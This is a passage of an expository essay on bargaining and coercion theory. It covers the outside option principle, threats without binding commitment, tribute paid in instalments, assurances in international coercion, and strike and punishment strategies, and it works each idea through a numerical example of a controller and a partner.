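The miner could return the soil gradually, but Wickelgren argues that the threat would still be irreversible as long as there was a last load, because each load leaves less to return. A continuing obligation is different, as in a case before Judge Richard Posner in which a coal company asked the court to make its customer keep buying coal under their contract. A month after each delivery, the parties would be in the same position as before it, and the seller would be earning its profit while they negotiated an end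 to the contract. The order would therefore have been an inside option, to which Nash's formula applies. Posner refused it, observing that it would give the seller leverage to extract more than it would have received in damages.

### Do people bargain this way?

*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the outside option principle against the conventional method, which treats an outside option as its holder's disagreement payoff and divides the remaining surplus equally. Economists call the conventional prediction "split the difference" and the principle's prediction "deal me out". The two predictions give the following shares for a controller that can leave for good.

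| Value of the controller's exit | Split the difference | Deal me out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 65 | 50 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 |

The subjects were students at the London School of Economics who had not studied bargaining theory. The "deal me out" prediction performed well compared with the conventional one, and Wickelgren describes it as much the better predictor.

This is good evidence against putting exit payoffs in the place of the disagreement point. It is weaker evidence about why people bargain as they do, because people who simply like equal shares would also be expected to follow deal me out. They would offer half to someone whose exit was worth 30, and would raise the offer to 60 only when the other party would otherwise leave. They could do this without working out the value of refusing an offer. Wickelgren makes a related point in the principle's favour. When both parties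 stand to gain from an agreement, it usually divides the gains more equally than split the difference does, so a taste for fairness is no reason to prefer the conventional method. He knew of no experiment on fairness in cases like *Peevyhouse*, where one party has to end up paying the other.

In later experiments, people have generally responded less to changes in their bargaining position than the theory predicts, though how much less varies widely between studies. They seem strongly drawn to an even split. This makes little difference to a controller with an exit worth 30, since the theory already predicts an even split in that case. But a controller that can earn 30 during a stoppage should perhaps expect somewhat less than the predicted 65.

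### When the principle fails

The principle holds under particular rules about who may leave and when. The 1989 survey describes it as worrying that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options using a somewhat different model, and calls for more research.

When a party may leave can also matter. So far, the controller could leave only after refusing an offer from the partner. In 1987, Avner Shaked instead let a party leave just after the other had refused its offer. He was thinking of markets in which traders quickly make binding deals by telephone, where a trader can call an offer final and hang up if the answer is no. Shaked found several equilibria, and the other party believes that the offer is final in only some of them.

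Being able to leave for a replacement worth 30 does not change the outcome. Watson, in *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options*, reports Osborne and Rubinstein's result that the exit has no effect if it is worth no more than δ² times what its holder would get as the first proposer without it. With δ at 0.9, the threshold is 42.6. The controller would rather wait for the partner's counter-offer than leave for 30, and the partner knows this.

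If the replacement is worth 60, the controller's share could be anything from 60 to nearly 100 when the parties are very patient. A partner that expects the controller to leave after a refusal would accept almost nothing, because refusing would leave it with nothing. The controller would leave if it expected that staying would make the partner stop believing its threats and offer it only 60. These expectations support each other, but so do expectations that give the controller a share of 60, and the model gives no reason to choose between them.

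The outcome is even less certain if both parties can leave in every period. Watson reports that Clara Ponsati and Jozsef Sakovics (1998) studied this case and found that every equilibrium gives each party at least its exit payoff. For a controller with an exit worth 30 and a partner with an exit worth nothing, this rules out only shares below 30 for the controller. Exits that neither party wants might still affect the outcome. If the parties decide simultaneously whether to leave, each may leave because it expects the other to, since staying alone would gain it nothing. A refusal then ends the relationship, so whoever made the offer can take everything above the other party's exit payoff. The controller would get 100 if it made the offer and 30 if the partner did.

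Watson's own result concerns an exit that only one party can take but that also gives the other a payoff. In his model, chance decides who makes the offer each period, and player 1 can leave after any refusal. Suppose the controller is player 1, each party is equally likely to propose, and δ is 0.9. A permanent shutdown would still give the controller 30, but the partner would now earn 65 from other work. In one equilibrium, the controller expects an average share of 50 from bargaining. That share is worth 45 after a one-period wait, so the controller would never leave for 30, and the exit has no effect.

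In another equilibrium, the controller expects an average of only 32.5. Waiting for that is worth 29.25, so it would leave after any refusal. The partner would then get 65 by refusing, so the controller can claim at most 35. When the partner proposes, it offers the controller 30, which makes the controller's average 32.5, as it expected. In a third equilibrium, the controller's average share is 33.3 and it is indifferent between leaving and staying. Having the option to leave can lower the controller's average share by up to 17.5 a period, even though nobody can force it to leave.

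This can happen only if leaving wastes very little. In this example, the partner would have to earn at least 63.3 after the shutdown, bringing the total with the controller's 30 to more than 93 of the original 100. The more patient the parties, the closer the total has to be to 100. If the partner earns nothing after a shutdown, as in the running example, the only stationary equilibrium (one in which the parties behave the same way in every period) gives the controller an average share of 50.

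Watson shows that such an exit can even be useful. In his example, an inventor can spend money to improve a product, which raises the gain from a manufacturer launching it from 2 to 10. If they negotiate only afterwards and split the gain equally, the inventor gets 5 instead of 1, so investing is worthwhile only if it costs less than 4. Suppose instead that a contract signed beforehand lets the manufacturer launch the product at any time by paying the inventor 9. If the product is good, there is an equilibrium in which the manufacturer launches it and keeps 1. If the product is poor, the manufacturer would lose 7 by launching at that price, so they negotiate a new price and get 1 each. The inventor now gets the entire gain of 8 from investing. The contract works because the manufacturer's outside option does not protect it as the principle would predict.

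So far, the replacement has been worth a fixed amount, but a replacement supplier or customer may bargain too. Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller who can trade with either a high-value or a low-value buyer. The seller corresponds to the controller, the high-value buyer to the partner, and the low-value buyer to the replacement. The principle predicts that patient parties will trade at the greater of half the higher value and the full lower value. If the buyers value the good at 100 and 30, the price should be 50, and if they value it at 100 and 60, it should be 60.

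This happens if the players' strategies depend only on their current situation. If their strategies can also depend on what has happened before, Abreu and Manea find that the seller can get any price from half the higher value to all of it. In the example with values of 100 and 60, the price can be anywhere from 50 to 100, so the seller might get less than the second buyer would be willing to pay. There may also be costly delays, or the good may go to the buyer who values it less. If chance decides which buyer the seller meets, the range of prices is narrower but still includes prices above and below the lower value.

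The two economists then look for reasonable restrictions on behaviour that would restore the principle. One is that a failed negotiation with a buyer should not greatly increase that buyer's relative chance of trading later. Another is that the seller should not approach a buyer in the hope that the talks will fail. Every equilibrium that meets both conditions agrees with the principle. For chance meetings, they instead require that meeting the wrong buyer should not affect the seller too much. These restrictions seem plausible and allow past events some influence, but they are additional assumptions, and a controller that starts talks with a second supplier mainly to frighten the first may be violating one of them.

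Private information can also change the value of an exit. If the miner in *Peevyhouse* does not know how much the farmer wants his topsoil back, he may offer more than 8,000 to reduce the risk that the farmer will insist on the work. Uncertainty then benefits the party with the exit, but it can also hurt that party. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* shows this for a seller who does not know how much a buyer values the good. A buyer with a low value can prove it by taking a long time to reply, since she loses less by waiting than a keen buyer would. But if the seller can break off the talks and sell on the open market, the low-value buyer cannot safely wait so long. The seller then finds it harder to tell the two types apart, and keen buyers no longer always accept the offer at once. As a result, the seller can end up worse off than with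 no other market.

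## A permanent shutdown that can be used only once

The bargaining models described so far mostly assume that an agreement holds once made. Without a court or other authority to enforce the agreement, a controller could take the partner's money and shut the partner down anyway. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) examines what a threat is worth in that situation.

In one model of threats, the threatener cannot commit to carrying out the threat if the victim refuses to pay, or to holding back if the victim pays, although a threat seems to need both commitments. In this model, the threatener can also carry out the threat only once. That assumption fits blackmail, since nobody can reveal the same secret twice, and it fits a permanent shutdown.

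*Schelling on bargaining* (2005), a set of lecture slides from the University of Helsinki, sets out a game of this kind. At the start of each period, the partner chooses a payment, which may be zero. The controller keeps the payment and then decides whether to shut the partner down. A shutdown ends the game; otherwise, the next period begins. In the running example, the old terms of 50 each stay in force until a shutdown, and any payment comes on top of them.

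### A costly threat earns nothing

If a replacement is worth 30 and δ is 0.9, the controller would lose 200 in a shutdown. Suppose it demands an extra 20 a period and can use its switch in any of the next ten periods.

In the tenth period, the controller already has whatever the partner has paid. A shutdown would cost it 200 and bring in no more money, so it doesn't use it. The partner foresees this and pays nothing. In the ninth period, the controller knows that the partner won't pay in the tenth whatever it does, so a shutdown would again cost it 200 for nothing, and the partner doesn't pay. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first.

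Removing the last period does not help the controller. After a refusal, a controller that waits gets at least 50 a period, even if the partner never pays anything. A shutdown would leave it with 30. The controller therefore never shuts the partner down in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, and the partner never pays. The demand fails even though the partner would lose 50 a period in a shutdown and only 20 by giving in.

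In many repeated games, a party accepts a loss now so that the other side will behave better later. A permanent shutdown rules this out because there are no later rounds. The controller has spent 200 and has nothing left to threaten the partner with, since the partner has already lost everything the controller could take. The controller also has no future payments to look forward to.

The same is true of any fixed number of costly punishments, as Schwarz and Sonin (2004) point out in a footnote to *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*. Suppose the controller can suspend the partner three times, for one period each, at a cost to itself of 20 each time. When it has one suspension left, using it would cost 20 and leave it with no threat, so the partner ignores the threat. When it has two left, using one would cost 20 and leave it with a single suspension that the partner would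 ignore, so the partner ignores this threat too. The same argument applies when it has three left, so three suspensions are no more effective as a threat than one.

### A profitable threat with a last date

If the replacement is worth 60, a shutdown gains the controller 10 a period, or 100 in total, so the partner has good reason to believe that the controller will punish a refusal. The problem now is whether the partner can also believe the controller's promise to spare it if it pays.

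The game again lasts ten periods. In the last one, the controller gains 100 by shutting the partner down, even if the partner has just paid it 30. Since paying would not prevent the shutdown, the partner pays nothing. In the ninth period, the controller therefore expects no payment in the tenth, and a gain of 100 is worth only 90 if it comes one period later, so it shuts the partner down in the ninth. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the controller shuts the partner down in the first period and receives no payment.

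This result is bad for both of them because the relationship produces 100 a period and the replacement only 60. If a court would enforce a promise by the controller never to use the shutdown, the partner could buy that promise for any sum between 100 and 500, and both would be better off. Without enforcement, a larger payment doesn't help, because a controller that has just received 300 can still gain 100 from a shutdown.

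Schwarz and Sonin mention one exception, a payment that makes the attack itself less attractive. In a legend they cite, the citizens of Rome gave Attila the Hun all their gold, which left the city hardly worth conquering.

### Paying for peace period by period

If bargaining has no final period, the partner can pay the controller a little in every period, and the controller would then lose future payments by shutting the partner down.

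Suppose the partner pays the controller p each period. Once the controller has received a payment, a shutdown is worth 100 to it. Waiting is worth the discounted value of all later payments, δp/(1 − δ), or 9p when δ is 0.9. The controller therefore waits if p is at least 11.1. The partner would lose 500 in a shutdown, and paying p every period forever costs it 10p, so it is willing to pay up to 50 per period.

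The plan must also say what happens if the partner pays too little. Suppose both then expect that the partner will never pay again and that the controller will shut it down at once. These expectations justify each other, because a controller that expects no more money prefers 60 to 50, and a partner that expects a shutdown has no reason to pay. The threat is therefore credible, and in this equilibrium the controller never has to carry it out.

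The lowest payment gives the controller barely more than a shutdown would. *Schelling on bargaining* puts the minimum at (1 − δ) times the gain from carrying out the threat, or 10 a period, which is what the shutdown is worth. The lowest payment here is 1.1 higher because the controller decides whether to shut down after it has been paid. Leppämäki (2025), in *Money Or Reputation*, finds something similar in a model of blackmail, where the victim pays a premium that compensates the blackmailer for not taking the money and revealing the information anyway. In the running example, the premium shrinks towards zero as the parties become more patient.

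| Controller's replacement value | The threat has a last date | The threat has no last date |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | No payment, no shutdown | No payment, no shutdown |
| 60 | No payment, immediate shutdown | Payments of 11.1 to 50 a period, or no payment and immediate shutdown |

The last entry in the table is a weak prediction, because both the controller's payoff and peace itself depend on what the parties expect of each other. A controller with a replacement worth 60 might get 61.1 a period or the whole 100. Shavell and Spier claim only that a stream of payments is an equilibrium of the game without a last date.

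The stream explains why people have so often paid for peace in instalments. Schwarz and Sonin note that some medieval cities made annual contributions to stronger neighbours, and that the Mongols, with relatively small forces, collected modest but regular tribute from the lands they had occupied. These examples only illustrate the point, because regular tribute has other advantages too. For instance, few cities could have raised the whole sum at once.

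### When the partner sets the payment

Schwarz and Sonin reach a much sharper prediction by making time continuous. In their model, a strong country can start a war at any moment, and a weaker one pays it to keep the peace. The weaker country chooses its initial rate of payment and can then change it only gradually. A war ends the game and destroys some of what the two countries jointly had.

Under their Proposition 1, peace without payments is possible if and only if the strong country expects to do no better from war than from the status quo. If it expects to do strictly worse, every subgame-perfect equilibrium is peaceful. This is the case of the controller with a replacement worth 30.

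Proposition 3 concerns a war from which the strong country would gain. If payments don't affect how the war would turn out, a constant payment can keep the peace, even if both sides dislike risk. Suppose that after a shutdown the controller would have an equal chance of ending up with 80 or 40. A controller that dislikes risk would prefer a guaranteed amount somewhat below the average of 60 to that gamble, and the partner would rather pay that amount than lose everything.

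According to Proposition 4, the strong country's payoff in any subgame-perfect equilibrium is what it would have got by going to war at the start. The weaker country gets the entire gain from avoiding war. With a replacement worth 60, the controller therefore gets 60 and the partner 40, and the other divisions in the table are no longer equilibrium outcomes.

They disappear because the payments cannot jump. Suppose the controller has been getting 80, and the partner begins to cut its payments. When the controller's total has fallen to 79, a shutdown would give it only 60. Even if the controller is sure that the payments will soon stop altogether, it does better to keep collecting them until its total falls to 60 and then shut the partner down. A threat to shut the partner down at the first cut is not credible, so the partner can safely bring the controller down to 60.

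Schwarz and Sonin apply this to a manager whose only sanction is to fire a worker. The worker has to make just enough effort to leave the manager indifferent between firing and keeping him, and all the bargaining power is his. In the running example, the old terms guarantee the controller 50. A manager often has no such guarantee. If a new worker would be worth 30 to the manager, the present one could let his work slip until he too was worth only 30. (A manager who can impose small penalties, or merely risk a disaster, is in a much stronger position, according to their Proposition 5.)

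The result depends on who sets the payment, even though the controller's switch is the same in every case. If the controller makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, it would get nearly 100 because its threat is credible. If the two parties take turns making offers and are patient, they settle on 60, by the outside option principle.

The result also depends on how finely the partner can adjust its payments. A partner that pays once a year can withhold a whole year's money, and a controller that concludes from a missed payment that no more will come may carry out the shutdown immediately. This brings back the equilibria in which the controller gets more than 60. Workers can easily reduce their effort gradually, so the model fits the manager's case better than it fits annual tribute.

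### Payments that strengthen the controller

A concession can make the next demand harder to refuse. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, gives the example of Hawaii, which signed a trade agreement with the United States in 1876. Hawaii's sugar industry came to depend on American importers, and when the agreement came up for renewal, the United States used that dependence to demand exclusive rights to Pearl Harbor. When Czechoslovakia ceded the Sudetenland to Germany in 1938, it also gave up its border fortifications.

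If both parties are risk-neutral, meaning that an extra unit is worth the same to them however much they already have, the weaker country need not refuse the first payment in such cases, even though it knows where paying will lead. Schwarz and Sonin show (Proposition 2) that some stream of payments will then always prevent war. They construct it so that the strong country is indifferent at every moment between attacking and waiting. The weaker country still prefers to pay because payments only move resources from one side to the other, while war destroys some of them.

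One of their examples, multiplied by ten to match the running example, shows how such payments can settle down. Suppose a shutdown would be worth 10 a period more than the old terms if the partner were paying nothing, and 10 + 10c/(c + 10) more if it were paying c. A payment of 10 would raise the value of a shutdown to 15, so 10 would no longer be enough to prevent one. A payment of 15 would raise the value to 16, and a payment of 16 would raise it to 16.15. The payments rise towards a limit of about 16.2, where they equal the value of a shutdown. In the early periods, the controller will accept less than a shutdown is currently worth, because its position improves while it waits.

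Peace can also fail if the parties are risk-averse. Schwarz and Sonin's example involves no chance, so risk aversion matters only because an extra unit is worth less to a party the more it has, and each further loss hurts more than the one before. In the example, war would always leave the strong side with 2 more than it was receiving just beforehand. At a discount factor of 0.9, the payments that keep it indifferent between war and peace then rise by about 0.64 a period and never level off.

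The weaker side's utility when it pays c is −eᶜ, where e is about 2.72. An increase of 0.64 in the payment multiplies its disutility by about 1.9, while discounting reduces it by only a tenth. The discounted disutility therefore grows each period, and the total has no limit. The disutility of a war is large but finite, so the weaker side prefers to fight at once. If both sides were risk-neutral, the payments would rise by only about 0.2 a period, and discounting would keep their total disutility below that of a war.

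Schwarz and Sonin suggest that this may be why Nicholas II of Russia and Louis XVI of France would not compromise with their opponents, since any concession would have helped them ask for another. They also discuss the appeasement of Hitler in these terms. The model shows that such a refusal can be rational, but showing that these rulers reasoned this way would require much more historical evidence.

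In the same way, a partner might let the controller end the relationship now if the first concession would lead to endless others. The partner would need to know whether the controller's gain from a shutdown levels off as the payments rise.

### Why targets doubt that yielding will save them

Political scientists use the term "assurance" for a promise to spare a target that complies. Thomas Schelling observed in 1966 that a threat to shoot someone who takes another step works only if that person believes he won't be shot if he stops. According to Pauly, later writers tended to take this belief for granted, since punishing is a burden and a coercer would seem to have no reason to take it on after getting what he wanted.

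The running example shows when that argument holds. A controller with a replacement worth 30 would not shut down its partner, whether the partner had paid or refused. With a replacement worth 60, it would shut down the partner in either case. A single payment does not change whether the partner or the replacement is worth more from then on, so if the threat to shut down a partner that refuses is credible, the assurance that one that pays will be spared is not. With a stream of payments and a replacement worth 60, both are credible, because the controller earns more than 60 from a partner that keeps paying and only 50 from one that has stopped.

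Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, make the same point about powerful states, whose strength makes their threats more credible and their assurances less so. They asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to respond to an imaginary dispute with China, varying China's power and its record of restraint. Greater power had both effects, while a record of restraint made China's assurances more believable. Respondents were more willing to comply when they believed both the threats and the assurances, so people evidently think about what will happen after they give in. It is harder to judge from a survey about a hypothetical crisis whether governments weigh this in the same way.

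Kydd and McManus, in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, find that threats are useful in a wide range of disputes, because both sides usually prefer many possible settlements to war and a threat can secure a better one. In their model, assurances are necessary only when war would result without them.

Pauly argues that targets have reason to worry even about a threatener that would lose by punishing them. The threatener may want to set an example. In 1975, after Cambodia seized the American ship *Mayaguez*, Henry Kissinger argued for air strikes even once the crew was free, so that others would take note. A threatener may also have allies who want more than it does and can inflict the punishment themselves. Or the target's concession may reveal something that changes the threatener's mind, as when a government admits to a weapons programme that turns out to be larger than anyone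 had suspected.

In negotiations with Libya over its nuclear programme, the United States and Britain dealt with this last fear by showing Muammar Qaddafi what they already knew. Pauly reports that the invasion of Iraq and the capture of Saddam Hussein, which made American threats very credible, led Qaddafi to ask for assurances rather than just give in. He agreed to abandon the programme in 2003. The assurances were enough to get that agreement, but eight years later American and British air power helped to overthrow him.

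Pauly studied four countries under pressure over nuclear weapons and found that they gave way when assurances, rather than threats, became more credible. Four cases cannot establish a general rule, and one episode fits the finding poorly. In 2003, Iran scaled back its weapons work under severe military threats, although nobody had tried to assure it. Pauly points out that the concession was only partial and that Iran's leaders soon began to look for assurances. A target may accept a weak assurance if the threat is severe enough.

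The law can sometimes provide the assurance. Levmore and Porat's *Threats and criminal deterrence in several dimensions* considers a robber or kidnapper who threatens a worse crime unless the victim surrenders. The law should normally punish the worse crime much more severely than the threat, to discourage him from committing it. In the running example, a penalty of 150 for a permanent shutdown would turn the controller's gain of 100 into a loss of 50. The partner would then be safe whether or not it paid, so it would stop paying.

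### Lifting a suspension and promising not to destroy

A controller that has not yet used a permanent switch can keep its promise not to use it by continuing to do nothing. Schelling thought this made such a promise easier to believe than one from someone who is already inflicting harm and has to promise to stop. Years of restraint are some evidence that it will continue. But the promise has no end date, and a single breach shuts the partner down permanently. If the partner pays 15 and the controller shuts it down anyway, the partner loses the 15 and 500 in future earnings, and cannot retaliate.

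An offer to lift a suspension promises a particular act at a particular time, so the partner can test it by paying 15 and seeing whether the controller switches it back on. If the controller doesn't, the partner has lost 15 and perhaps another period's earnings of 50, and it can stop paying. The two sides can also exchange part of the payment for part of the relief, one step at a time. Pauly objects to the common practice of counting the removal of sanctions as a reward, because it is the end of a punishment. A target that expects the punishment to continue whatever it does has no reason to give way. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and chose to defy the inspectors.

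The more a suspension hurts the controller, the easier it is to believe that the controller will lift it. If the replacement is worth 30, the controller gains 20 a period by restoring the old terms. If the replacement is worth 60, the controller would lose 10 a period by restoring them, and the partner would have to make up that loss for as long as it wanted to stay switched on.

A permanent shutdown also works poorly for a controller with more than one demand. If the controller wants both a lower price and faster delivery, a partner that concedes only the price may still be shut down for slow delivery. South Africa's leaders faced a similar problem in the 1980s, because giving up their nuclear weapons would not have freed them from sanctions imposed over apartheid. Pauly recommends attaching a separate punishment to each demand, so that the target gets some relief for each concession. A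 controller could do this by suspending different parts of the partner's business and lifting each suspension when the partner meets the matching demand.

But the controller can also reimpose a suspension it has lifted. In August 2023, the United States agreed to unfreeze 6 billion dollars of Iranian oil revenue if Iran released five American detainees. Iran released them in September, and the money went to Qatar, which was to oversee its use. After Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, the United States pressed Qatar to freeze the money again before Iran had received any of it.

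## Temporary sanctions that can be lifted and repeated

A costly threat fails if the controller can use its switch only a fixed number of times, because the partner can ignore the threat of the last use and therefore all the earlier ones. This argument doesn't apply if the controller can suspend the partner as often as it likes, because there is no last suspension to reason back from. The controller still loses 20 in each period of suspension, but it may accept this loss if its later terms depend on it.

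### Why a union would strike

The standard model comes from labour disputes. In *Striking for a Bargain between Two Completely Informed Agents* (Fernandez and Glazer, 1991), a union and a firm take turns proposing a new wage, with no deadline. After each refusal, the union decides whether to strike for one period. If it strikes, neither side earns anything in that period. Otherwise, work continues at the old wage. Once an offer is accepted, the wage is fixed permanently. Hans Haller and Steinar Holden had published essentially the same model in 1990.

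In one equilibrium, both sides always propose the old wage, and neither accepts anything worse. The union never strikes, because it would lose a period's pay and the firm would still offer only the old wage.

In another equilibrium, the union strikes whenever the firm refuses one of its offers, but keeps working after refusing an offer from the firm. Ozkardas and Rusinowska (2014), in *On equilibrium payoffs in wage bargaining with discount rates varying in time*, call this an alternating strike strategy. If the union fails to strike when this strategy requires it, both sides switch permanently to the first equilibrium, in which the union gets only the old wage.

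A strike costs the union one period's pay, but if the union doesn't strike after a refusal, it loses any hope of a raise. Nobody has to impose this loss, because once the union has let one refusal pass, the firm expects it to let the next one pass too. While the firm expects that, a strike can't gain the union anything.

Houba and Wen (2007), in *Extreme Equilibria in a General Negotiation Model*, give a general condition under which a party will carry out a costly threat. It will do so if the act and the bargaining that follows are worth at least as much to it as taking its best payoff now and then facing its worst equilibrium. The difference in value between the good and bad futures therefore has to cover the cost of carrying out the threat. A permanent shutdown leaves no such difference because no bargaining follows it.

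### The controller's best terms

Suppose the controller uses one-period suspensions in the same way. It suspends the partner after the partner refuses its offer, but lets the old terms continue after it refuses the partner's offer. The partner comes back undamaged, so the relationship can still produce 100 a period.

Let x be the controller's share when it proposes and y its share when the partner proposes. A partner that refuses earns nothing for one period and then gets 100 − y. A controller that refuses earns 50 for one period and then gets x. Each proposer offers the other party just enough to accept:

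100 − x = δ(100 − y), and y = (1 − δ)50 + δx.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

x = (100 + 50δ)/(1 + δ), and therefore y = (50 + 100δ)/(1 + δ).

With δ at 0.9, the controller gets 76.3 when it proposes first and 73.7 when the partner does. Ozkardas and Rusinowska (2012) report in *Wage bargaining with discount rates varying in time under exogenous strike decisions* that Haller and Holden found the same formula for a union that has committed to striking only after the firm refuses.

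Without a commitment, the controller must also want to suspend the partner when the time comes. If the partner refuses the first offer and the controller suspends it, the controller loses 20 in that period but gets 73.7 instead of 50 in each later period. At the time of the decision, the extra 23.7 a period is worth about 213, far more than the 20 lost.

An impatient controller would care less about those later gains. If both parties have the same discount factor δ, the controller will suspend the partner as long as 20 ≤ 50δ²/(1 − δ²), which requires δ to be at least 0.53. A controller with no replacement would lose 50 in each suspension, so δ would have to be at least 0.71.

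No equilibrium gives the controller more than 76.3 as the first proposer, because the plan already combines the harshest punishment it can impose on a partner that refuses with the most it can earn while refusing an offer itself. The lowest share is 50, which the controller gets in the equilibrium without suspensions. It can't get less because it can always reject every offer and leave the old terms in force.

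*Inefficient equilibria and lockouts in wage bargaining* (Ozkardas and Rusinowska, 2014) shows that an employer can use alternating lockouts to push the wage below its old level. With an old wage of 50 out of 100 and δ at 0.9, workers who proposed first would get 26.3, the same amount the partner gets here.

### Why the controller gets 76 instead of 65

If every disagreement stops production, the controller's share approaches 65 as the parties become more patient. The controller does better by stopping production less often.

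| When the controller suspends the partner | Its share when it proposes (δ = 0.9) | Its share when the partner proposes (δ = 0.9) | Its share as δ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every refusal | 66.8 | 63.2 | 65 |
| Only after the partner refuses | 76.3 | 73.7 | 75 |
| Never | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A result by Busch and Wen explains why. When payoffs during a dispute follow a fixed schedule, the terms depend only on what each party would earn during the dispute when it is responding to an offer. The proposer gives the responder just enough to accept and keeps the rest, so the proposer's own income during a dispute does not affect the terms.

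When the partner is responding to an offer, the prospect of a suspension means it would earn 0 instead of 50 by refusing, so it accepts less. The suspension would also reduce the controller's earnings by 20, but this doesn't weaken the controller's terms because the controller is the one proposing. When the controller is responding, the prospect of a suspension would mean it could earn only 30 instead of 50 by refusing, so the partner could offer it less. The controller therefore does best to suspend the partner only after the partner refuses an offer.

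The limit of 75 matches the result of Shapley's method, which combined the controller's payoff under the old terms with the partner's payoff in a shutdown. In alternating-offers bargaining, both payoffs can occur, but in different periods, depending on who has refused an offer.

The plan can fail if the partner is less patient than the controller. According to Ozkardas and Rusinowska, Wilko Bolt pointed out in 1995 that alternating strikes are an equilibrium only if the union is no more patient than the firm. Suppose the controller's discount factor is still 0.9 but the partner's is 0.8. The equations would then give the partner 17.9 when it proposes. But the partner could make an offer that the controller is sure to refuse, earn 50 under the old terms, and accept 14.3 in the next period. This is worth 21.4 a period to the partner, so it would rather stall.

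The delay would be worth 82.1 a period to the controller. The two values add up to more than the 100 that the parties could share by agreeing at once, because the impatient side gets more now and the patient side gets more later. Houba and Wen find in *On Striking for a Bargain between Two Completely Informed Agents* that when the parties differ in patience, delay can be better for both than many immediate agreements. In the example, the controller can stop the partner from stalling by suspending the partner after every refusal, including the controller's own. The controller then gets 80 when it proposes.

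### Many equilibria and costly delays

If both parties are again equally patient, with δ = 0.9, any first-offer share from 50 to 76.3 can be an equilibrium outcome. For a share of 60, for example, both parties expect the controller's best equilibrium from then on if the partner refuses, and the old terms if the controller asks for more. Neither then has a reason to depart from 60.

Such expectations can also delay an agreement. Suppose the controller proposes first, and for three periods each side makes only offers that the other is sure to refuse, while the controller keeps the partner suspended. In the fourth period, they settle on 60 for the controller and 40 for the partner. The delay destroys about 190 of the 1,000 that the relationship is worth, and both would have been better off agreeing to the same terms at the start.

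But either side would lose by departing from the plan first. If the controller skips a suspension or makes a serious offer early, both sides expect the old terms from then on, which are worth 500 to the controller, compared with 519 for sticking to the plan. If the partner makes a serious offer in the second period, its first chance to do so, both sides expect the controller's best equilibrium, which leaves the partner with 263, compared with 324 for waiting at that point.

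Fernandez and Glazer proved that a strike can last several periods even though both sides are rational and fully informed, and suggested that the same might be true of tariff wars, debt negotiations and wars in general. In 1994, Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky traced such results to "money burning", the ability to destroy part of the surplus between offers. Slantchev applied the idea to war in 2003. In his model, two states that know everything about each other may fight before settling, because each expects worse terms if it tries to settle too soon.

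Busch and Wen show that if the parties are patient enough, any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each party more than its own worst equilibrium does can be an equilibrium outcome. In the running example, the worst equilibria give the controller 50 and the partner, in the limit, 25. Delay could therefore destroy almost a quarter of what the relationship can produce.

A theory that allows so many outcomes predicts very little. With δ at 0.9, the power to suspend the partner might be worth 26 a period to the controller, or nothing, and the model gives no reason to expect either. Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas (2020), in *Why Are There Strikes?*, describe a similar problem in war-of-attrition models, in which each side waits for the other to give up. These models have infinitely many equilibria, and it is unclear how a union and a firm would come to follow the same one.

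A small commitment can remove the ambiguity. Ozkardas and Rusinowska report Holden's result that there is only one equilibrium if the union binds itself to strike for two periods unless the parties agree sooner. Without such a commitment, the controller has to rely on something outside the model, such as custom or past dealings, to make the partner expect a suspension.

The evidence on delay is also inconclusive. Ozkardas and Rusinowska describe an experiment by Barry Sopher, published in 1990, in which people bargained over a shrinking sum of money. Theory predicted no disagreement under complete information, but disagreements were frequent and did not disappear over time. This shows that a lack of information isn't the only cause of delay, but the subjects may have made mistakes rather than followed strategies as elaborate as these. Chun and colleagues still take mistakes seriously as a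 cause of strikes. Since the 1980s, the dominant explanation for strikes in research has been that a firm knows more about its profits than the union does.

Chun and colleagues also show that caring more about the future can make strikes more likely. In their model, a strike can change the balance of power between a union and a firm for a long time, partly because a union that loses may dissolve.

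### Punishment when alarms can be false

A controller can also use its switch to enforce existing terms. Suppose the partner could cheat, for example by delivering poor goods and keeping the money it saves. The controller might adopt a trigger strategy, cooperating until it sees signs of cheating and then punishing the partner. The harshest version is the grim trigger, under which the punishment never ends. If the controller never made mistakes, this harshness would do no harm, because a deterred partner would never be punished.

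Suppose, however, that an honest partner appears to have cheated in 5 per cent of periods, perhaps because goods broke in transit. Assume that the controller always detects real cheating and starts the punishment in the period after an alarm. Without false alarms, the old terms would be worth 500 to the partner at δ = 0.9.

Let V be the value of the relationship to an honest partner that is not being punished. It earns 50 in the current period, and the relationship continues undisturbed with probability 0.95. If an alarm leads to permanent shutdown,

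V = 50 + 0.9 × 0.95V, so V = 50/0.145, or about 345.

If the alarm leads to a two-period suspension, the partner earns nothing for two periods and then returns to its normal position, which reduces the value of that position by a factor of 0.9², or 0.81:

V = 50 + 0.9(0.95V + 0.05 × 0.81V), so V = 50/0.10855, or about 461.

An honest partner thus loses 155 to false alarms under the grim trigger and 39 under the two-period suspension. The difference is large because a rare mistake becomes likely over a long relationship. The chance of at least one false alarm within 20 periods is 64 per cent, and under the grim trigger a single one ends the relationship.

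The grim trigger has the advantage of deterring larger temptations than the two-period suspension. Cheating makes punishment certain, whereas an honest partner avoids it with probability 0.95. Under the grim trigger, a partner that cheats therefore loses 0.9 × 0.95 × 345, or about 295, and will cheat only for a one-off gain larger than that. Under the two-period suspension, it loses only the difference in value between being in good standing now and being in good standing two periods later, so it will cheat for any one-off gain above 0.9 × 0.95 × (1 − 0.81) × 461, or about 75.

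| Length of punishment | Value to an honest partner | Largest one-off gain deterred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 478 | 41 |
| 2 periods | 461 | 75 |
| 3 periods | 446 | 103 |
| 5 periods | 422 | 148 |
| 10 periods | 387 | 215 |
| Permanent | 345 | 295 |

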